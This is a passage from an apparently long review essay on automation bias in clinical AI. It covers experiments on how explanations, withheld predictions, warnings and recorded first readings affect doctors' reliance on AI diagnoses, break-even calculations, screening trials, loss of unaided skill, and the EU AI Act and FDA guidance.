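Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the advice's format from that of its quality. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still performed better. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. They fairly object that this second analysis leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, but in those cases it is also hardest to separate the effect of a better explanation from that of a better answer.

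They suggest that a ranked list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. That would fit the four cases in which the list omitted the right diagnosis. In three others, the right diagnosis was ranked second, and radiologists may have erred simply because they trusted the ranking.

Other experiments suggest that support for an answer makes people more willing to accept it, whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and the model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer included a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time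 when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The answers with citations seem to have been different from those without, so the wrong answers with citations may also have been more plausible to begin with.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of the pattern. Explanations increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

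*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) found that physicians reading chest X-rays trusted explanations of the particular image more than explanations of how the AI works in general, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, likewise concluded that explanations can increase trust but may lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations too much.

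The effect of explanations probably depends on how much the person already knows. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, some of them written by a language model, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. An explanation can help people catch an error only if they know enough to see what is wrong with the explanation, and people with that knowledge may be the ones who need it least.

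### Withholding doubtful predictions

A different approach is to show clinicians nothing when the model is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with acute respiratory failure, the same condition Jabbour and colleagues used. The system showed inaccurate predictions to 125 clinicians and withheld them from another 134. Accuracy in choosing treatments was 55% in the first group and 62% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant.

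Withholding predictions also led clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before, at least, to miss more patients who needed treatment. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, as mammogram readers seem to do with an unmarked film.

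## What a clinician reviewing AI output can be relied on to catch

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) found that doctors who knew the AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore its advice still scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of that advice was wrong. Human oversight, in which a person reviews AI output and can reject it before it takes effect, ought to work best with reviewers like these.

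The 44 doctors in the 2025 trial, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that covered prompting language models and evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers offered half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases.

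Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The scores cover reasoning and proposed tests as well as the diagnosis. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

Both averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Even that figure includes doctors who never looked at the advice. It also compares wrong advice only with correct advice, because no group worked without ChatGPT. The study had no untrained group either, so the training may have helped somewhat.

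Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu point out in a published reply that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. They argue that the right amount of scrutiny depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the doctor, and on whether the two make different mistakes. This seems right, because a doctor who finds hard the cases the AI gets wrong will catch few of its errors, however carefully they check.

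### Shared errors in primary care

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) measured how much doctors' errors overlap with an AI's. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran without showing the doctors its suggestions, so the researchers still knew what it would have suggested. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

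Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time among doctors who could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time among those who could not. Only the 17-point difference might be automation bias, and it could be due to chance.

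The published counts also give a rough estimate of how often the first diagnosis was right. The estimate assumes that whenever the assistant was right, a doctor with the correct diagnosis was counted as agreeing with it.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor right, suggestion hidden | Doctor right, suggestion visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 points |
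| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | −18 points |

Doctors shifted their answers towards the assistant's by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so there is little sign that they could tell the difference. They did better on average with its help because it was right more often than not. It was wrong in 38% of consultations, a high rate that is partly due to the researchers choosing difficult cases.

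Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. Much of this pattern is probably an artefact of how they defined difficulty. They rated each case by how often doctors without the assistant got it wrong, based on only about three attempts per case. A case that three doctors happened to solve therefore counts as easy, and doctors with the assistant can only match that perfect score or fall below it. The researchers treat the result as exploratory.

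### When gains outweigh losses

The earlier break-even sum for an invented experiment has a general form. If *q* is the share of cases with bad advice, then:

*Net accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy with good advice + q × accuracy with bad advice*

Net accuracy falls to the unaided level at:

*Break-even q = gain from good advice ÷ (gain from good advice + loss from bad advice)*

In the primary-care simulation, the gain and the loss were about equal, so the break-even point is roughly 50%.

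The hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives a much lower figure. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points with the systematically biased one, so the break-even point is 2.9 ÷ 14.2, or about 20%. With heatmaps, it is 4.4 ÷ 13.5, or about 33%. But the heatmaps made no significant difference to accuracy, so the higher figure is weak evidence that they make a biased model more tolerable.

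In this calculation, *q* is the share of cases handled by the biased model, which is not the same as the share of wrong predictions. The standard model was sometimes wrong and the biased one sometimes right. The sum also assumes that:

- both models handle equally difficult cases;
- a false alarm costs as much as a missed disease;
- clinicians respond to bad advice in the same way when it is rare as when it makes up half of what they see.

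The last assumption is doubtful, because people who seldom see a system fail may trust it more. The result is also sensitive to the small gain from good advice. If the true gain were 1.5 points rather than 2.9, the break-even point would be about 12%.

An average can also hide a serious loss of accuracy for one group of patients. Suppose a model is biased only for people aged 80 or over, who make up a tenth of a hospital's patients, and that Jabbour and colleagues' figures apply. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see it rise from 73% to about 74.5%, while accuracy for the oldest patients would fall from 73% to about 62%.

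### What a large screening trial can show

AI support can still improve a workflow as a whole. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme, which compared AI-supported reading with the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI support also cut the screen-reading workload by 44%.

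The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding extra cancers. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. To count missed cancers, the trial used interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. These were only slightly rarer with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

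MASAI is good evidence that AI support did not make screening worse overall. It is weaker evidence of how well radiologists catch the software's mistakes, because its results combine the cancers the software flagged with those it missed. Screening could improve overall despite the sharp fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found on cancers the software missed.

### Reviewers who reject good advice

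A reviewer can also make a system's output worse by overruling it when it is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of doctors using GPT-4, a model that is now long out of date. In late 2023, fifty US doctors worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

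Doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored far higher, so some probably rejected or ignored good advice. But that may not explain the whole 16-point gap. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while doctors wrote their own and may have received worse answers. The scoring also rewarded listing the evidence for and against three possible diagnoses, which a language model does readily and a doctor short of time may not.

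Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most.

These mistaken rejections matter more when the system is more accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. A reviewer who corrects half of its errors raises accuracy by five percentage points, but loses that gain by overturning one in 18 of its correct answers.

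In the primary-care reconstruction, doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions gave the right diagnosis about six times when the assistant was wrong, and gave a different diagnosis 16 times when the assistant was right. This comparison may make the assistant look better than it was, because it could rate more than one diagnosis as highly likely. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors using the assistant and the assistant alone.

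### Recording a reading first

Recording a first reading is an imperfect safeguard. The Milan radiologists who did so still abandoned a correct first reading in about a third of the altered cases. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller loss among 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones.

Each participant judged whether X-rays from three examinations of the arm or hand showed an abnormality. They answered first unaided, then after seeing a heatmap, and then after seeing the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, and one of its wrong diagnoses had a stated confidence of 99.3%.

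| Participants | AI right: before and after | AI wrong: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3, though both drops could be due to chance. Without the AI's advice, both groups had been more accurate on these examinations than on the ones the AI got right. Their mistakes therefore differed from the AI's, so they should have been well placed to catch its errors.

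The losses are smaller than in many of the other experiments, but this is weak evidence that answering first helps, because the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's diagnosis first. The conditions were also poor. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, and their unaided accuracy was only 52% on a yes-or-no question.

### Warnings about error

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning makes people more careful. The participants were students and online volunteers, not clinicians. They decided whether a tissue sample showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for one type of sample, which made up 10 of the 60 cases.

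In the first experiment, people misclassified 13% of those samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read neither. A general warning also reduced errors in the second experiment.

The third experiment added a group working without AI, which misclassified only 4% of the samples. People using the AI misclassified 35% without a warning and 32% with one, so the warning removed very little of the harm. Many participants followed the AI when it was wrong, even though more than 80% of those who had used it said they had noticed errors and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%.

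A warning about the particular case may be more useful. In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a score and traffic-light colour supplied by three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

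This is the most promising result for any of these safeguards, although the researchers had planted the errors. Other models may easily spot an error planted in an otherwise sound answer, but they are less likely to spot one they would make themselves. If they miss it, a green light beside the wrong diagnosis could make it more persuasive.

### Monitoring overrides

Hospitals could also monitor how often clinicians override the AI. None of these experiments tested whether monitoring reduces errors, and the override rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

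A high override rate is no more reassuring. In the primary-care reconstruction, doctors departed from the visible suggestion in 38 of 140 consultations (27%), but only about six of those departures led to the right diagnosis. In 16, the assistant had been right, and in another 16 the doctor replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

Recording first readings would make overrides easier to interpret, provided the hospital also checked them against the diagnosis that later proved correct and broke the results down by patient group.

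### Keeping unaided skill

All of these safeguards depend on clinicians being able to find the right answer themselves, and routine use of AI may erode that ability. Sánchez reviews a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous). After AI became routine, doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before.

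That is about a fifth fewer, but it comes from a single before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed over the same period. Randomised trials have found large gains in detection while the AI is on, including a rise from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial. A clinic could therefore find more adenomas overall even as its doctors became worse at finding those the AI misses.

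Vicente and Matute found a related effect in their third experiment. Once the AI was off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 6% of those who had never used it. The warning helped more here, reducing the error rate to 15%.

Any loss of skill would also make wrong advice appear less harmful in later studies, because the unaided accuracy used as the baseline would be lower, even though patients would be no better off.

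### Rules in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

The article does not yet apply to medical AI. Amendments that delay the rules for high-risk systems were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The compliance deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*.

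Vicente and Matute note that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. Their results suggest that awareness offers weak protection. A provider could meet the article's awareness requirement with a warning much like the one that barely reduced errors while the AI was on.

The US FDA considers automation bias when deciding which software to exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), last revised on 29 January, software can be exempt only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA says that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify. Software that analyses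 medical images, including the mammogram and X-ray tools, does not qualify either.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and in one respect it is looser than the 2022 version. The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that software offering a single recommendation can now avoid device regulation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA previously expected software to offer more than one option. Cooley also observes that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004.

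More recent experiments support the FDA's concern but cast doubt on its remedy. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had more than 12 minutes per case, training in critical evaluation and access to other references, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Evidently, doctors can have the time and information to review a recommendation and still miss that it is wrong. The FDA says in its guidance that developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not ask developers to measure how often clinicians catch the software's errors.
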